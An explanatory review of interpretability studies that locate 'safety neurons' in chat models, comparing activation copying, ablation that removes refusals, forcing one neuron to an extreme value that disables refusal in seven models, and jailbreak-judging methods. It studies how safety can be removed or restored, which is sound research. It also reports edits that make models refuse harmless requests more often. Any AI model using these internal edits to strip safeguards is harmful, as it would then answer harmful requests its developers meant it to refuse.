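Copying all 352,256 neuron activations in Llama-2 would make the SFT model behave exactly like the DPO model, because the two differ only in how (IA)³ scales those activations. Copying enough neurons is therefore guaranteed to recover all of the DPO model's safety. The experiment tests how few neurons are needed to recover most of it, and finds that only 5.7% are enough.

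However, that percentage understates how much of the DPO model contributes. Activations copied from its late layers depend on its earlier layers, including many of the 332,256 neurons outside the safety set. Since most of Llama-2's safety neurons are in late layers, this could account for much of the recovery. A cleaner test would give the SFT model the DPO model's learned factors for only the 20,000 safety neurons, then run it without copying any activations. If its answers were just as safe, the case that a small set of neurons is responsible would be much stronger.

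The set is also larger than "5%" suggests. It contains 20,000 neurons, an average of 625 in each of Llama-2's 32 layers. The procedure overwrites all 20,000 activations at every token, almost five times the number of entries in the residual stream. The main test covers the whole set at once, so it is evidence about the set, not about each neuron in it. Some of the neurons may have no effect on safety or even reduce it.

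It would be hard in any case to measure how much each neuron contributes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that when activation patching is used to estimate the effect of a single component, the estimate can contain hidden interactions with other components. Suppose that copying neuron A alone lowers the cost score by 1 point, copying neuron B alone also lowers it by 1, and copying both lowers it by 6. Then A contributes 1 point without B and 5 points with it, and neither figure is its true share. Among 20,000 neurons, about 200 million pairs could interact this way, as could larger groups.

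Toxic neurons also explain only part of how DPO reduces toxicity in models larger than GPT-2. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) studied four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Mistral-7B, and found that these neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. The rest came from shifts spread over a majority of the MLP neurons, which seems at odds with the idea that a small set of neurons is responsible for safety.

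The two results can be reconciled. Chen and colleagues copied the activations of a great many neurons, not only toxic ones. Training may also make widespread changes when a fraction of them would be enough. A reply that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, so an intervention strong enough to produce the apology may restore most of the safe behaviour, even if it is much weaker than the full effect of DPO. The copying experiments therefore support the claim that a few percent of the neurons can produce most of the safe behaviour, but they don't establish that safety training acted only on those neurons.

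Chen and colleagues acknowledge that copying activations is not a practical way to make models safe. It requires running a safety-trained version of the same model alongside the unsafe one for every word, and anyone who has that version could use it to answer instead. The researchers suggest looking for a way to obtain suitable activations without first training such a model.

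## Does switching safety neurons off stop a model refusing?

Switching safety neurons off, known as ablation, tests whether a safe model needs them, whereas copying their activations into a less safe model tests whether they are enough to produce safe behaviour. In three studies of finished chat models, switching off less than 1% of the units removed most of the usual refusals. Two of the studies also looked at what the models wrote instead, and found that harmful answers rose less than refusals fell, sometimes far less.

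### How the three studies choose neurons

All three studies pick neurons within a single chat model, so none of them can use the change score, which compares two versions. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, by Sam Herring and two colleagues at the AI company Nous Research, compares two sets of prompts instead. Its method, contrastive neuron attribution, records each MLP neuron's activation at the last token of every prompt and takes the difference between two averages:

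δᵢ = mean(aᵢ on harmful prompts) − mean(aᵢ on harmless prompts)

The candidates are the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences, positive or negative, excluding neurons that are strongly active on almost any text. The differences are calculated in the same way as the refusal direction, but on MLP neurons instead of the residual stream. Like the change score, they don't depend on a neuron's output vector.

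*Perturbation Probing* does take the output vector into account. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The paper defines a refusal signal as the average logit of words that tend to open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of words that tend to open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". From a neuron's output vector one can work out how much each unit of its activation adds to this signal. The method then runs each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once in an altered form that the model recognises less readily as harmful, and ranks neurons by

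importance = effect of one unit of activation on the signal × change in activation

Suppose neuron A's activation changes by 2 between the two runs, but each unit adds only 0.01 to the signal. Neuron B's activation changes by 0.5, and each unit adds 0.4. Ranking by activation change alone puts A first, but this formula multiplies the two numbers, which gives A 0.02 and B 0.2. When the researchers ranked neurons only by how much their activations changed, removing the top 50 had less effect than removing the top 10, because some of the extra neurons had the opposite effect.

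For each weight-row neuron and each of 200 harmful texts, Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the layer's output would change if that row or column were set to zero. They keep only the neurons whose effect exceeds a threshold on every text. This step uses no harmless prompts, so a row that the model needs to process any text can qualify as a safety neuron. Some such rows do qualify, since the researchers found some of the same neurons when they ran the search on Wikipedia articles.

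### How far refusals fall

Herring and colleagues tested eight chat models on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each model refused.

| Model | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93 | 12 |
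| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 8 |

Switching off safety neurons cut refusals by more than half in six of the eight models. Model size doesn't explain the exceptions, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen lost about a third of its refusals while smaller and larger Qwen models lost nearly all of theirs.

These figures are uncertain. A second test in the same paper, which used far fewer prompts to select the neurons, left Llama-3.1-8B refusing 5% of requests, compared with 34% in the first. The choice of prompts could explain that difference, but not why Llama-3.2-1B refused 43% of requests before ablation in one test and 90% in the other. The paper attributes the different baselines to the smaller selection set, but the choice of neurons has no effect on an unaltered model, so something else about the measurement must have differed.

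Side effects were small. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within one point of its original level. The text also stayed fluent by the paper's measure, but this only counts repeated word sequences, so it would miss nonsense that doesn't repeat itself. Steering the whole residual stream along a fixed direction at full strength did much more damage, reducing MMLU accuracy to nearly zero and making six of the eight models highly repetitive. At moderate strength, though, steering reduced refusals by a comparable amount.

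The paper reports no ablation of random neurons. Its nearest equivalent is a comparison with base models, in which the same procedure changed the content of answers without affecting refusal. Zhao and colleagues do include a random control. They switched off about 0.5% of weight-row neurons in three chat models and averaged the attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Unaltered | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
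|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 |

Switching off the safety neurons lowered average scores on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems by 1 to 3 points, at most 1.2 points more than switching off random neurons did, so the ablation did not simply break the models. However, random neurons are a weak control, because the selector keeps only neurons with a large effect on their layer's output and most random neurons have a small effect. A fairer comparison would use equally influential neurons chosen on harmless text.

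As Zhao and colleagues switched off more of the safety neurons, attack success stayed low at first, then rose sharply at 0.1% of neurons in Mistral, 0.15% in Llama-3 and 0.3% in Llama-2.

*Perturbation Probing* shows a similar jump on a finer scale. The researchers used 16 harmful prompts to rank neurons in Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 MLP neurons. They then tested the model on 200 new HarmBench requests with different numbers of the ranked neurons ablated.

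| Neurons switched off | Change in refusal signal |
|---|---|
| 10 | −1.8% |
| 20 | −39.7% |
| 50 | −56.6% |
| 100 | −64.3% |
| 200 | −71.3% |
| 50 random neurons | +0.2% |

Most of the effect appears as the number of neurons switched off rises from 10 to 50, and the next 150 add only 15 percentage points. The results for small numbers of neurons are less certain than the table suggests, because removing ten neurons cut the signal by 56% in the paper's comparison of methods for selecting neurons. On the 16 original prompts, removing the 50 neurons reduced the signal by 64%. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%, and removing 50 from early layers changed it by 0.7%.

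The researchers also tested whether these 50 neurons could trigger a refusal. They recorded the neurons' activations on harmful prompts and patched them into runs on six harmless prompts, and the model refused all six. In Qwen3-4B, these neurons are therefore necessary for most of the refusal signal and sufficient to trigger a refusal, though six prompts is a very small sample.

The effect was weaker in other model families, so a result from one family is a poor guide to others. Removing 50 neurons reduced the signal by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, while removing any number of neurons had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. The paper attributes the lack of effect to Gemma-2's extra rescaling step after each block.

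### Early layers or late ones?

Zhao and colleagues switched off safety neurons layer by layer, starting from the input. Llama-2 and Mistral had almost completely stopped refusing by the 10th layer, and Llama-3 by the 16th. When they started from the output instead, this happened only after they had switched off nearly all the safety neurons. They conclude that the first several layers handle safety together.

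The other two studies instead found their neurons mostly in late layers. The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B lie in the last fifth of the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the top 200 neurons identified by contrastive neuron attribution were in the last three layers.

These results can both be right. Most of the units that Zhao and colleagues found are in attention, which the other two studies did not search. Early attention may be needed to recognise what the user wants, and late MLP neurons may be needed to turn that into a refusal. If so, removing either would stop the refusal.

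The late position of safety neurons may also have little to do with refusal, because the method seems to select mostly late neurons whatever the task. Herring and colleagues used the same method to select neurons for naming capital cities and for making verbs agree with their subjects. In Llama-3.2-1B, 86.5% of the capital-city neurons and 82.5% of the verb-agreement neurons were also in the last three layers.

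### What the models write instead

Zhao and colleagues and Herring and colleagues both identify refusals by keywords, which can overcount or undercount them. When Herring and colleagues steered two Qwen models along a fixed direction at full strength, the text became so garbled that the keyword classifier counted 98% of one model's answers and 100% of the other's as refusals. More often, keyword matching counts an evasive answer as a successful attack.

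Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured the size of this second error. Five people rated 1,361 answers to harmful requests on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank 17 methods of attack in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The researchers' own scoring rule, StrongREJECT, overstated success by only 0.01. It asks a language model to judge three things and combines them:

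score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is rated 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but offers only generalities might be rated 0.25 on both, which gives it a score of 0.25, whereas a search for refusal phrases would give it full marks.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) calls a phrase search a weak proxy for compliance and compares six newer, more elaborate judges. Human annotators counted only 73 of the 330 answers in one of the paper's two test sets as successful attacks, even though none of the 330 contained an explicit refusal. StrongREJECT agreed with the annotators on 93% of these answers, compared with 85.5% for a judge that gives a single overall verdict.

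Both papers studied jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safeguards. Souly and colleagues found that these prompts often make a model less capable, which adds to the number of useless answers. Ablation does not change the prompt and hardly affects MMLU scores, so the overcount may be smaller for ablation.

In the Llama models, ablation reduced refusal rates by an average of 54 percentage points, while scores on a StrongREJECT-style rubric rose by about 6%. In the four Qwen models, refusals fell by 67 points and scores rose by 31%. Ablation therefore seems to have led to much more harmful content in Qwen but little more in Llama. The rubric that Herring and colleagues describe rates harmfulness, deception and dangerousness instead of specificity and persuasiveness, so its scores are not comparable with those of Souly and colleagues.

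The Qwen3-4B experiment gives the most detailed picture. The model complied in only 3 of 520 answers, each time with a disclaimer. In 296 answers, a warning replaced the stock refusal, and another 96 answers became hard to classify. Asked for an article denying climate change, for example, the model supplied a title and an opening paragraph. The researchers conclude that the 50 neurons control how the model words a refusal, not whether it refuses. That conclusion fits the 296 warnings better than the 96 unclear answers, some of which had begun to do what the user asked.

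The size of the refusal signal helps explain the warnings. If the signal starts at 10 and falls by 64%, it is still 3.6, so words such as "Sorry" remain more probable on average than words such as "Sure". A third kind of opening, such as "This is illegal", can then become more probable than both.

A smaller test in the same paper seems to conflict with this account. On the prompts used for ranking, removing 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into what the paper calls compliance. That is hard to reconcile with 3 out of 520, unless the smaller test counted warnings as compliance.

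### Self-repair

Identifying refusals by keywords tends to exaggerate what an ablation achieves. Self-repair, also called the Hydra effect, tends to reduce the measured effect because other components make up for part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another increased its contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with how much that logit fell when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3.

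Ranking components by the damage from removing each one would give this head a score of 0.2 instead of 0.5. If self-repair were complete, the head would score 0, which is one reason to ablate neurons in groups. Self-repair could also explain why refusal in Zhao and colleagues' experiments held up at first and then collapsed, if the early removals left enough backups in place. But a simple threshold would produce the same pattern, because a model keeps refusing as long as refusal is even slightly more probable than the alternatives.

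Self-repair is too irregular to correct for with a fixed factor. Rushing and Nanda found that it varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes more than made up for the original loss. Possibly 30% of it came from rescaling the residual stream before the final prediction, which involves no backup component. Removing a component often shrinks the stream, and rescaling then magnifies what is left.

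There is some evidence of self-repair in refusal itself. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They found sets of features whose removal made the models comply with harmful requests, but some of these features had been inactive on those requests. Removing inactive features should have no effect, yet when they left these out of the ablation, Llama complied with 372 of 861 requests instead of about 600, and Gemma with 103 instead of about 280. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features made Llama comply with none of the requests and Gemma with five.

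The inactive features probably switched on because the others had been removed, but it is less clear that they form a reserve mechanism for refusal. In Llama, most of the newly active features responded to the marker that opens the text, and about a third had descriptions related to punctuation or programming. Some may have switched on only because removing the other features disturbed the model.

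*Perturbation Probing* tests MLP neurons more directly for self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for neurons that are switched off. If nothing else in Qwen3-4B reacted, switching off the 50 neurons would lower the refusal signal by 38.5, the sum of their contributions. The measured fall was 37.9, so the rest of the model compensated for almost none of it. These neurons are close to the output, so few later layers could compensate. In Llama-3.2-3B, the signal fell 11% more than predicted, which is the opposite of self-repair.

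Switching off more neurons doesn't always have a bigger effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers selected a separate set of neurons for each of the first four tokens of a typical refusal. Switching off one of these sets made the model comply with 14 of 16 requests, but switching off all four made it comply with only one.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that models repair themselves at all. They studied four chat models that had to judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer. They varied the strength of that signal and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

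contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the unaltered model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The constants "own" and γ are specific to each later unit. For 52 of the units γ was negative, so they already opposed the main neurons in the unaltered model.

Suppose one neuron adds 3 to a signal and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, so together they contribute 2. If a researcher removes the first neuron, the second subtracts nothing, and the signal falls by 2 instead of 3. No backup has switched on, although the smaller drop looks like compensation. In this case ablation gives the neuron's net effect correctly but understates how strongly it writes to the residual stream.

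The same framework shows that setting a neuron to zero can also overstate its role. Here are two invented neurons, with λ calculated from the formula of Ahmad and colleagues:

| Neuron | Activation on harmful request | Activation on harmless request | λ when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −3 |

For neuron A, zero lies midway between the two activations, so ablation removes only the difference between harmful and harmless requests. For neuron B, zero lies well beyond the harmless value. Ablating it sends a signal three times as strong as a harmless request would, and the model may stop refusing for that reason. Ahmad and colleagues did not test refusal, so it is unknown how many safety neurons resemble B. The study of vision-language models described earlier largely avoids this problem by replacing each activation with its average on safe requests instead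 of zero.

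## Why do studies count anything from one neuron to twenty thousand?

Published counts of safety neurons range from one to 20,000. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, largely disabled refusal in seven chat models by altering one MLP neuron in each. Chen and colleagues copied the activations of 20,000 neurons to restore safe behaviour. Studies of the same model also disagree, so the choice of model is not the main reason for the gap. In Qwen3-4B, Kazemi and colleagues altered one neuron, while *Perturbation Probing* switched off 50 others.

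The table lists the main studies, roughly from the smallest count to the largest. Of the researchers who switched parts of a model off, only Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, did so to make it refuse more.

| Study | What counts as a neuron | Selector | Intervention | Number or share | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | MLP neuron | Estimated influence on refusal | Forced to an extreme value | 1 | A single layer |
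| *Perturbation Probing* | MLP neuron | Activation change × effect on refusal words | Set to zero | 50 (0.014%) | Last fifth of Qwen3-4B |
| *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* | One output of an MLP matrix or of attention | Classifier, then a test of each neuron | Set to its average on safe requests | 48–130 (about 0.01%) | Mostly middle |
| *Targeted Neuron Modulation* | MLP neuron | Activation gap between harmful and harmless prompts | Set to zero | 0.1% | Last tenth or so |
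| Zhao and colleagues | Row or column of any weight matrix | Change in the layer's output | Set to zero | Under 1% of parameters | Early ones matter most |
| Eswar and colleagues | Row of any weight matrix | Attribution methods | Set to zero | 1–2% of rows for hate and crime | Early or late, depending on the method |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neuron | Change score | Copied from the DPO model | 20,000 (2.9–5.7%) | Mostly late, but first and last in Gemma |

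### What counts as one neuron

An MLP neuron has a gate row and an up row. Eswar and colleagues count these as two neurons, and they also count each row of the attention matrices as a neuron. By their definition, Llama-2-7B would have about 1.36 million neurons instead of 352,256, so "1% of neurons" could mean about 13,600 units or 3,500.

The unit sometimes changes when one paper cites another. In 2024 Wei and colleagues weakened safety training by removing about 3% of a model. Kazemi and colleagues describe this as 3% of neurons, while *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* describes it as 3% of parameters. The second description is correct because the method ranks individual weights, as Li, Su and colleagues explain in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026). In a model the size of Llama-2-7B, 3% would be about 200 million weights but only about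 10,600 MLP neurons. Li and colleagues compared four methods for locating safety in a model, with units ranging from one weight to a whole layer.

### How the score affects the list

Even when studies count similar units, different scores favour different parts of the network. Most of Zhao and colleagues' safety neurons for Llama-2-7B-Chat were in attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, one of Eswar and colleagues' selectors placed 78% of its top rows in the gate and up matrices of the MLP blocks and only about 15% in attention. The models and the aims of the two searches differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But it would be risky to conclude from either list alone that refusal lies in attention or in the MLP blocks.

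*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) tests whole weight matrices instead of scoring neurons. It moves the matrices from a safety-trained model into a version of the same model without safety training, and measures how much refusal comes with them. In two pairs of models, the MLP weights brought over at least 2.7 times as much refusal as the attention weights on every set of harmful requests. This is good evidence that MLP weights can supply more of the behaviour, but attention could still be necessary for it. Zhao and colleagues tested whether it is necessary by removing rows.

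Small changes to a score also affect which neurons are selected. *Perturbation Probing* scores neurons partly by their effect on typical opening words. Narrowing its list of compliant words from five to two kept 78–86% of the 50 selected neurons. Expanding the refusal words from one to three kept only 54%, and switching to a different refusal word left an overlap of 30%. The researchers expected this because each word defines its own direction in the residual stream, so a neuron whose output vector promotes "Sorry" may do little to promote "Unfortunately".

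By contrast, the choice of prompts had little effect on this list. When the researchers split their prompts randomly in half, the two halves produced lists that shared 47 of their 50 neurons. A list can therefore be very reproducible under one score and still change substantially under a slightly different one.

### Where the list stops

A selector ranks every neuron it examines, so researchers have to choose how many of the top-ranked neurons to count as safety neurons. Chen and colleagues stopped at 20,000 because copying that many restored most of the DPO models' safety. Safety improved gradually as the number rose, so a lower target for restored safety would have produced a smaller set, and a higher one probably a larger set.

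The researchers used the same number of neurons for all three models, so Gemma's smaller share (2.9%, against 5.7% in Llama-2) reflects its larger total and does not mean that safety is more concentrated there. *Targeted Neuron Modulation* instead fixes the share at 0.1%, which comes to about 130 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and over 2,000 in Llama-3.1-70B. The paper uses that share because it reliably changed behaviour at every model size, and does not claim that it is the smallest that would.

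In Zhao and colleagues' method, the number of prompts also acts as a cutoff. A neuron has to qualify on every harmful text, so adding texts can only shrink the set. According to Li and colleagues, a neuron qualifies in the published code if it ranks among a fixed number of top scorers in a matrix. If each of 1,000 neurons had a 99% chance of qualifying on any one text, independently of the other texts, about 134 would remain after 200 texts.

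In *Perturbation Probing*, the effect of switching off more neurons starts to level off at around 37, which the researchers rounded up to 50. Switching off those 50 in Qwen3-4B left much of the refusal signal in place. Switching off 1,000 reversed the signal's sign, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers changed the signal by at most 1%. This suggests that neurons well outside the top 50 also contribute to refusal.

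In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 50 neurons stopped 5 of 12 refusals. Removing 1,000 stopped all 12 but degraded about half of the answers, so some of the additional neurons must have been needed for writing in general. How many neurons to count depends on how much lost refusal a researcher wants to explain and how much other damage is acceptable.

### One neuron forced to an extreme value

The single-neuron result depends mostly on the kind of intervention. Kazemi and colleagues studied five Qwen3 models and two Llama-3.1 models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They held the activation of one MLP neuron at a constant value and tested each model on 100 harmful requests that they had not used to choose the neuron or the value. The attack success rate averaged 91.7%, compared with 93.1% for the method of Arditi and colleagues, which removes the refusal direction from every layer.

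A language model judged each answer and counted it as a success if it was coherent and did not refuse, so these figures don't rely on searching for refusal phrases. A separate safety classifier, which checked whether the answers were unsafe, gave nearly the same averages (91.9% and 91.6%). The intervention therefore did more than change the wording of refusals, unlike removing the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B.

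But this was not ablation. The researchers forced the neuron far outside its natural range, to the opposite side of zero from its usual value on harmful requests. If a neuron has output vector d and activation a, forcing the activation to m changes what the MLP block adds to the residual stream by

change = (m − a)d

Setting m to zero produces a change of −ad, which removes the neuron's own contribution. When m is much larger than a, the change is close to md for any prompt, much like a steering vector, which adds the same vector to the residual stream each time. The neuron's gate and up rows no longer affect its activation.

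Suppose a model refuses when one entry of its residual stream is above 3. On a harmful request, one neuron has an activation of 2 and adds 1 to that entry, and the rest of the model adds 5.

| Neuron's activation | Neuron adds | Rest of the model adds | Total | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (natural) | 1 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| −20 (forced) | −10 | 5 | −5 | No |

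The neuron supplies a sixth of the signal, and the model still refuses without it. But forcing the neuron to an extreme value cancels everything the other components contribute. An experimenter who tried only the extreme value might conclude that refusal depended on this neuron.

The neurons that Kazemi and colleagues chose do carry information about harm, though, because they are strongly active on harmful requests and nearly inactive on harmless ones. The researchers also tried forcing single entries of the residual stream instead of neurons, but the best entry reached a success rate of only 45% in Llama-3.1-8B and 39% in Qwen3-8B. They take this as a sign that MLP neurons are more meaningful units than residual stream entries. The result also fits the steering explanation, because a neuron's output vector changes many entries at once and can point along the refusal direction more closely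 than any single entry can.

The side effects are another sign that the intervention was extreme. It lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and by 18.2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. A gentler version, which adjusted the intervention to how strongly the neuron had responded to each prompt, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points and still reached a success rate of 90.4%. Most of the damage therefore came from changing the neuron's activation on harmless prompts, where it is normally low. The gentler version still changes the activation strongly on harmful requests, so its success doesn't show that the neuron's natural activity makes the model refuse.

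The experiment shows that refusal can be controlled through one neuron, but it doesn't establish that refusal is computed there. Other work suggests that the computation is spread more widely. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of a model that build up the refusal direction. They removed the direction from the outputs of separate attention and MLP blocks rather than from the residual stream, then stopped intervening on the blocks that made little difference. In four models, they had to keep intervening on 10 to 13 blocks, or 28–48% of the components before the point where they measured the direction. This preserved 88–101% of the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream.

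In Qwen3-4B, one of the models studied, 11 blocks were needed. So one extreme activation can override refusal in this model even though the signal it overrides comes from many places. Similarly, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* shows that stopping a refusal need not remove the information on which the model bases it. After the refusal direction was removed in three families of models, a classifier could still read moral content from the models' activations with perfect accuracy.

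A model may have more than one such neuron. Kazemi and colleagues found three neurons in Qwen3-14B that could each disable refusal on its own, and they suggest that the model has several refusal gates. They tested only a handful of candidates in each model, so there may be more. Their count of one is the number of neurons they had to alter to disable refusal, which can be far smaller than the number that take part in it.

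### An audit of the selectors

Researchers usually test the neurons that their own selector picked, which makes it hard to tell whether another selector would have done better. Eswar and colleagues ran the same test on seven selectors. They zeroed the rows each selector ranked lowest and, separately, the rows it ranked highest. If a ranking is right, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and removing the highest-ranked ones should do a lot.

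They began with ordinary text prediction in five base models. Two of the selectors are attribution methods, which divide an output score among the parts of the model that produced it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes shares of the score back from the output one layer at a time. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the score is to each part along a path from a neutral starting point to the input. Simpler selectors use the average size of a row's output or, in the Wanda method, the size of its weights and inputs.

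The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Rank agreement compares the ranking from 8 text samples with the ranking from 128, where 1 means identical order. The perplexity figures, where lower is better, are for the model without the 30% of rows that the selector ranked least important.

| Selector | Rank agreement | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
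| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most reproducible rankings were by far the worst, because they consistently marked rows as dispensable that the model could not work without. Reproducibility therefore does not prove that a selector has found the right neurons. Chen and colleagues, for example, found more than 95% overlap between the safety neurons from five training runs, but the evidence connecting those neurons to safe behaviour comes from the copying experiments.

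Eswar and colleagues then studied refusal in four chat models. They looked for rows that favour compliant openings, such as "Sure", over refusing ones, such as "Unfortunately", and do so more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones. Zeroing these rows should make a model refuse more. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows picked by attribution methods raised refusal of requests involving hate and crime from at most 49% to 82–95%. Refusal of the matched harmless requests stayed at 8% or below.

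As a control, the researchers zeroed random rows, matching the number in each layer of the LRP set. The refusal rate on crime was 26% with random rows zeroed and 93% with the LRP rows zeroed. On hate, the rates were 27% and 81%. The effect therefore depended on which rows were zeroed, not just on how many were zeroed in each layer. Zeroing rows selected by average activation made the model refuse less, with refusal on hate falling from 49% to 12%.

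The successful edits also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For medical and legal requests, the edits had to remove 5–15% of all rows, and at the upper end of that range the model lost most of its general ability, so the results for hate and crime are more useful as evidence about refusal.

### Different rows, similar refusals

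LRP and integrated gradients both made the models refuse more, but largely by removing different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% from each method using the Jaccard index:

overlap = rows on both lists / rows on at least one list

The result was between 3% and 6% for every model and kind of harm. If each list has 1,000 rows, the two lists share about 58 to 113. Two random lists would share about 10, so the methods agree more than chance would predict, but around nine in ten rows on each list are missing from the other.

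The paper concludes that refusal is redundant, with many different sets of rows able to produce it. The experiment supports the slightly narrower claim that there are many ways to make a model refuse more, because the researchers removed rows that promote compliance. They did not test whether the rows that normally produce refusals are equally interchangeable, and they say explicitly that they did not test whether any of the sets is necessary.

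The better attribution method depended on the model. Integrated gradients did better in 9 of 10 comparisons in the two small Llama-3.2 models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method did better in half of the comparisons, though the paper describes LRP as the better method for Qwen overall. The paper presents this as a reversal between the Llama and Qwen architectures, but model size could be responsible instead, because the larger Llama model's results were closer to Qwen's than to those of the small Llama models.

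*Perturbation Probing* reports a similar reversal with other selectors. In Qwen3-4B, switching off the ten neurons ranked highest by the paper's method reduced the refusal signal by 56%, compared with 41% for the best gradient-based method. In Llama models, the gradient-based methods did better. A selector that works in one family may therefore miss more important neurons in another. A difference between two models' safety neurons may also partly reflect how well the selector suits each model.

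*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* provides more direct evidence of redundancy. It searched ten vision-language models for safety neurons in three rounds, disabling the neurons found in each round before starting the next, to expose any that self-repair had hidden.

The first round found 38–78% of the total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons, which suggests that few were left. In Gemma-4-31B, they found 64, 29 and 30, so there was no sign that a fourth round would have found none. That model's total of 123 partly reflects the decision to stop after three rounds.

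Some neurons found in the later rounds may not be backups. They may have been active all along but missed the first time, because each round re-ranked the candidates and tested a limited number of them. Even the full sets didn't account for all refusals. Holding all the neurons at their safe averages reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests similar to those used in the search, leaving plenty of refusals in place.

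Some models appear to have more redundancy than others. Siu and colleagues tested this by removing the refusal direction only from the blocks outside their main set. The attack success rate was 1.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral-Small and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. Reaching the two higher rates took many more blocks than the main set contains. Mistral-Small and Qwen3-4B therefore seem to carry some of the refusal signal outside the blocks that matter most.

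### Is there one set of safety neurons?

Redundancy makes it difficult to define "the" safety neurons even after researchers agree on a unit, a score, a cutoff and an intervention. Suppose a model refuses whenever neuron A and at least one of neurons B and C are active. If all three are switched off, restoring A and B brings refusal back, and so does restoring A and C. Removing A alone stops refusal, and so does removing B and C together. A study could therefore count one, two or three safety neurons, depending on whether it counts the smallest set that stops refusal, the smallest set that restores it, or every neuron involved.

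Adding parts does not always add safety, so taking the largest set does not avoid this. *Localizing Safety Alignment* found that giving an unsafe model more MLP blocks from its safety-trained version sometimes made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and that a selected group of blocks could do better than all of them together. A block's effect therefore depends on which others are already there, and a search that adds one block at a time could end with a different set if it started with different blocks.

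Siu and colleagues examined this problem for whole blocks. Their search sometimes had to choose between blocks whose removal made no measurable difference, so they repeated it, choosing among those blocks at random. The resulting sets differed but shared a core of 8–12 blocks, so at this coarse level, part of the result seems to be a property of the model. The neuron studies have not found a comparable core, and the small overlap between LRP and integrated gradients suggests that finding one will be harder.

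Li and colleagues propose the useful standard that a real safety region should stay the same when researchers use different harmful prompts to find it. They suggest that existing methods may fail to meet this standard because the relevant parts vary with the input, the region has no sharp boundary, or other neurons compensate when some are unavailable. The experiments on cutoffs and repeated searches make the last two explanations plausible for individual neurons.

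On current evidence, researchers can define a set of neurons that has a measured effect on refusal in a particular model under a stated intervention, but not a definitive set of safety neurons. Chen and colleagues' 20,000 neurons and Kazemi and colleagues' single neuron are both sets of the first kind, and neither number is an estimate of how many neurons a model uses to refuse.

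## How does neuron activity become a refusal?

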